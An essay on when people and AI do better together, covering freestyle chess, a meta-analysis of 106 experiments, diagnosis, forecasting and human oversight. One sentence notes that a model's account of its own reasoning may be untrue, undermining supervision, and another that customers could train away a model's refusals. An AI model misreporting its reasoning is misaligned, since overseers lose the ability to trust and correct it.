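The best-known case of complementarity comes from chess. Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year, he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a PC running chess software during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in fast games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. He described the match in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*. He thought the software had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics, because it kept both of them from blundering.

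In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Teams that included a person beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer designed for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Several groups of grandmasters entered with several computers each, but two American amateurs with three computers won. They were very good at getting their computers to examine positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good process could beat a strong player with a worse one.

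A single tournament is weak evidence, and later data are more mixed. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, examined all eight events in the largest freestyle series, which ran from 2005 to 2008. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers playing alone, using a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. The freestyle entrants chose the move Stockfish rated best more often, taking 85 of the top 100 places on this measure, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers' errors.

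Both results can be true, because a team can make fewer mistakes than a computer but larger ones. If a team finds the best move 70 times in 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the others, it loses three pawns' worth of advantage, while a computer that finds the best move only 60 times but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the others loses two. The computers' lead in Regan's data came mainly from one set of matches with longer thinking times than the freestyle events, so the comparison was a little unfair to the teams. People were probably still helping, though by less than Kasparov's account suggests.

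Chess programs kept improving. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) put the leading program, Komodo, almost 450 rating points above any living player. A person can expect to score about 7 per cent against an opponent that much stronger. In the final of a leading computer tournament that year, 53 of the 64 games between the two best programs ended in draws. To improve on such a program's play, a human partner would have had to recognise the few positions in which it was wrong, despite being far too weak to beat it.

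Chess writers commonly date the end of the teams' advantage to about 2014. They infer this mostly from the ratings, since the big freestyle series had ended six years earlier, but the inference is strong. It would mean the partnership stayed useful in chess for 16 years after León, close to the 15 that Licklider had guessed for symbiosis in general.

### What 106 experiments found

Chess has an unusually clear goal, so other work might suit teams of people and AI better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers.

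Vaccaro and colleagues express each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of +0.64 puts the average team at the 74th percentile of the comparison group, and a *g* of −0.23 puts it at about the 41st.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
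| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Creative tasks may have been an exception. On those tasks the pair did better than either alone, and although that gain could be due to chance because its confidence interval includes zero, the result was significantly better than on decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often contains routine parts that AI can fill in around a person's idea. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each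 made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

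A user can correct some of an AI system's errors and still make the overall results worse. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. If its user corrects 5 of the 10 errors but overturns 9 right answers, the pair gets 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right. The user can point to the five errors they fixed but may never learn about the nine they introduced. Changing answers helps only if more than half of the changes are right, and here only 5 of 14 are. Meeting that threshold gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI is right in 99 of 100 cases, a user who corrects the only error but overturns two right answers lowers the score to 98.

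The same user could still be valuable if their objections sent cases to another reviewer instead of replacing the AI's answers. The user disputes 14 of the 100 cases, and the AI is right in 81 of the other 86. If the reviewer settles 80 per cent of the disputed cases correctly, about 92 of the final answers will be right. The reviewer has to get at least 10 of the 14 right to beat the AI alone, which may be difficult, since the disputed cases are probably the hard ones.

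Only three of the experiments tested such an arrangement, fixing in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would do. Their average *g* was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way helps. Researchers had more often tried explaining the AI's answer to the user or showing how confident the AI was, but neither made a significant difference. The systems were much weaker than today's, but the result is a reason to doubt that explanations alone will make people better judges of an AI's answers.

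Results also varied enormously around the averages, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular team. The meta-analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, where a team might help most. AI has overtaken people at many tasks since 2023, so new experiments would probably include more cases of the kind in which teams did worse than AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that adding a person has repeatedly lowered performance on decisions where AI is already stronger, unless somebody designed the collaboration deliberately. The review relies on the same meta-analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

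### How a weaker partner can still help

People can improve on a stronger AI if they bring something it lacks. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier work listing possible sources, including different information, objectives and models of the world.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people working with AI still do better than AI alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors with AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of error, which tended to cancel out.

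Pooling answers in this way is different from letting one person make the final decision. Suppose two AI models are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time, and all three err independently. A majority vote will be right 86 per cent of the time, because the doctor, though less accurate, decides the cases where the models disagree. If the two models always make the same errors, they outvote the doctor every time they are wrong, and the group is right only 80 per cent of the time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a scientist and an AI may also rely on the same papers, data and assumptions, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

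Microsoft published the most striking recent comparison of doctors with AI in *Science* in October 2026, but it did not test doctors working with the AI. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses a coordinating program to run a simulated panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system selects questions about the patient's history, chooses tests based on the answers, and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

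Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors correctly diagnosed 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors scored 47 per cent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the doctors worked individually, without specialist teams, and that simulated cases do not show what would happen to real patients.

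The study has no results for doctors using MAI-DxO, so we don't know whether they would have raised or lowered its 83 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues' findings suggest that doctors would lower it if they simply made the final decision, because the AI alone did so much better than the doctors alone. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with doctors' independent ones. Adding a third group of doctors who have seen the system's assessment would help to show whether they improve on it.

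*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of deciding how much stock to order: people with recommendations from a standard ordering algorithm, a language model deciding alone with those recommendations, and people making the final decision with help from both. Averaged over three scenarios, the third arrangement scored 0.534 and the better of the other two scored 0.484, a gain of about 10 per cent. People can therefore still add something to a decision, even against a fairly demanding baseline, since the people without the language model had the algorithm's help. The gain is very unlikely to depend on which participants happened to take part, but three scenarios are too few to show how well it would carry over to other shops and products.

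In programming, whether a person and an AI do better together than either would alone can depend on what researchers measure. The people who worked with OpenAI's code critic mainly filtered out its false alarms. This helps somebody who has to investigate every report, but not somebody who cares only about finding bugs. The person's contribution will shrink if AI critics raise fewer false alarms.

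### Forecasters who are about as good as AI

In forecasting, by contrast, people and AI are now nearly equal. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals in the 2026 comparison still ranked above every individual AI system.

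*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AFP reported that AI systems took first and second place when the cup ended in September.

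These contests also compare people with AI instead of combining them, though the near-tie makes a combination look promising. Suppose a person gives two events probabilities of 90 and 50 per cent, an AI system gives them 50 and 90 per cent, and both events happen. The person and the AI each have an average squared error of 0.13. Averaging their forecasts gives 70 per cent for both events, which lowers the error to 0.09. Averaging would not have changed the error if their forecasts had been the same.

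A team of people and AI systems would need good members as well as different ones. A team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points below the professionals, while a team of the best ten nearly matched them. If AI keeps improving, the person may become the weak member, so researchers who want to measure what people add to forecasts should do so soon.

### AI designed for collaboration

Most of these experiments added a person to a system that could already produce an answer alone. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan want researchers to design AI for collaboration from the start. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think AI research devotes too much effort to it, partly because of economic incentives and the culture of computer science.

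Their first proposal is "white box" agents, which reveal their sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work. Instead of just handing a lawyer a finished contract, as an ordinary agent might, a white-box agent would show where each clause came from and what it had assumed, so the lawyer could change an assumption before the agent built the rest of the contract on it.

To build such agents, developers need process traces, which are step-by-step records of how people do a job. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings has no information about the sketches and revisions that led to them. Programmers have published huge numbers of code repositories that record the steps in their work, but lawyers, doctors and many scientists have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents had learned to produce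 only finished programs in machine code. They think programmers would have found those agents dystopian because people could not have worked with the output.

The programming example also counts against Unger and Narayanan, because programming has the best process traces and is the field where agents have gone furthest in working alone. They acknowledge that companies are already collecting traces of other jobs in order to automate them. Meta, for instance, records its employees' keystrokes. The readable steps that make collaboration possible also provide the training data for replacing the person. A model's account of its steps is also useful only if it is true, which has been a problem for every attempt to supervise AI by reading its reasoning.

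Unger and Narayanan also want agents fast enough for real-time interaction. They write that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, you would at best be delegating to him. A quick exchange lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent has spent hours on it. It might also produce ideas that voting cannot. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that two partners who exchange information can reach an answer that neither first proposed. But Bainbridge's warning about machines that work too fast for anyone to follow still applies, so a good collaborator has to answer quickly and then wait for the person to catch up.

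### Thinking Machines and local knowledge

Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, gives a reason to expect that people will still have something to add. Its July 2026 statement, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because useful knowledge is scattered among many people. For example, a shopkeeper rearranging a display knows things about the customers that nobody has written down and that may have changed by next month. The statement argues that AI has to work with such people because no central system can collect what they know.

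The statement makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where people can state a fixed goal exactly and there is no hidden knowledge. This fits the history of freestyle chess well. The computers had all the information about a position that the grandmasters had, so once the computers evaluated positions better, the grandmasters had nothing to contribute.

Hayek's argument shows that an AI system needs the shopkeeper's knowledge, but not that the shopkeeper has to keep making the decisions. Cameras, sales records and recorded conversations might capture enough of that knowledge. The company answers that people keep producing this knowledge by doing the work. It cites Toyota, which brought expert craftsmen back to its production lines in 2014 so they would keep developing the skills needed to teach the machines. Researchers could test this by giving an AI system all of a shop's records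 and measuring whether the shopkeeper still improves the system's decisions a year later.

Thinking Machines wants to make it easier for people to contribute. It calls the usual interface "a small text box and a long wait", and is training models to handle live speech, gestures and interruptions. It also objects that the common measure of progress, the length of tasks AI can finish alone, doesn't show what people and machines can accomplish together. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to Microsoft's study. But Thinking Machines sells tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in claiming that every organisation needs its own model.

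The statement extends the argument to alignment. If a few companies decide the values of all AI, anyone who takes control of them gains enormous power, so Thinking Machines would let organisations train their own values into a model's weights. The company acknowledges that people could use the same power to make a model harmful. This is a serious safety problem, because a customer who can change a model's values can also train away its refusals. Spreading control protects people from a single bad owner controlling all AI, but makes it more likely that someone will own a dangerous model.

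### The economics of keeping a person involved

Economists who favour AI that complements workers care about power and pay as well as output. Erik Brynjolfsson, also at Stanford, argued in a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, that workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them and keep it when machines make them more productive. He thought businesses, researchers and governments all had too much incentive to automate. Thinking Machines makes a related political argument that governments and companies would have less reason to care what people need if they no longer depended on people's work.

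The opposing case is that automation is often cheaper and better, and this case has become stronger as AI has improved. Suppose AI assesses insurance claims for $1 each and makes 10 errors per 100 claims. Adding a person costs another $10 per claim and cuts the errors to 8. The pair is complementary, but the insurer spends an extra $1,000 per 100 claims to avoid two errors, or $500 per error. If an error costs the insurer only $200, it will use AI alone.

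That choice may be bad for everyone else. If each error also costs the customer $2,000, the person is well worth the money, and a law that made the insurer pay for the customer's loss would give it a reason to keep them. This is the best economic argument for steering AI towards complementing people, because it is based on a loss that companies don't have to count when they decide whether to automate. But it works only if the person reduces errors. If the person raises them from 10 to 14, like the user who overturned nine right answers, making the insurer liable gives it another reason to automate.

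Augmentation does not always protect workers. If a tool lets each claims assessor handle twice as many claims and the number of claims stays the same, the insurer needs half as many assessors. Requiring human involvement can also harm people who have no access to an expert. If AI can diagnose a rare disease in a town without a specialist, requiring a specialist's approval may make patients wait months for an answer they could have had that day.

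Unger and Narayanan hope to change AI's direction partly through the market. They report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration between people and AI after full automation disappointed them. Companies may well keep people in work where AI still fails. If AI stops failing there, keeping them would depend on people serving some purpose other than improving the result.

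### When a person adds no accuracy

A defendant could accept that software predicts reoffending better than any judge and still want a judge to pass sentence. A judge has to hear the defendant's objections and give reasons, and has legal authority that the public can withdraw. These make the sentence legitimate even if the judge is less accurate than the software, but only if the judge actually decides the case. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends makes the process look legitimate without providing any of them.

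*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also objects to keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop. It proposes allocating authority according to demonstrated competence while still holding people accountable. But a person cannot fairly be held accountable for a decision they had no real power to change. One solution is to make people responsible for what they do control. A hospital director, for example, could be responsible for choosing the AI system, deciding which patients it may assess, monitoring its results and compensating the people it harms, without having to check each diagnosis.

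The power to refuse can be valuable even when the AI is right, and counting right and wrong answers would miss that value. A patient who turns down an operation may agree with the AI's diagnosis. An engineer who refuses to run a system that identifies protesters may object to it precisely because it is accurate. Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing applies here, because both people accept the calculation but reject the purpose. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out an order has to worry that some will refuse, but an AI system that does the officials' work may remove that check.

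To refuse an AI system's action, a person needs a way to stop the system, an understanding of what it is about to do and why, and time to think. The organisation must be able to do without the system for a while, or the person will not dare to stop it. The organisation also must not punish people for delays that turn out to be unnecessary. People need to keep enough skill to take over, or be able to find someone who can. *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes measuring some of these conditions, including how easily people can take back control, how their skills decay, and whether institutions become locked in to particular tools.

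Keeping a person for these reasons can still reduce accuracy. The user who lowers the score from 90 to 86 adds four errors per 100 cases. If the same user also prevents a disaster once in 10,000 cases, they add 400 ordinary errors for each disaster they prevent. That might be a good tradeoff at a chemical plant and a poor one in a hospital, where an ordinary error can kill someone. Allowing the person only to stop a decision and send it for review would avoid many of those errors.

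An organisation also has to find out whether the person is using that power. An official who approves 10,000 recommendations in a row may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped reading. An agency could check by inserting 20 recommendations that any attentive official should refuse, while making sure none of them takes effect. If the official approves 15 of the 20, the agency should not tell the people affected that a human makes the decision.
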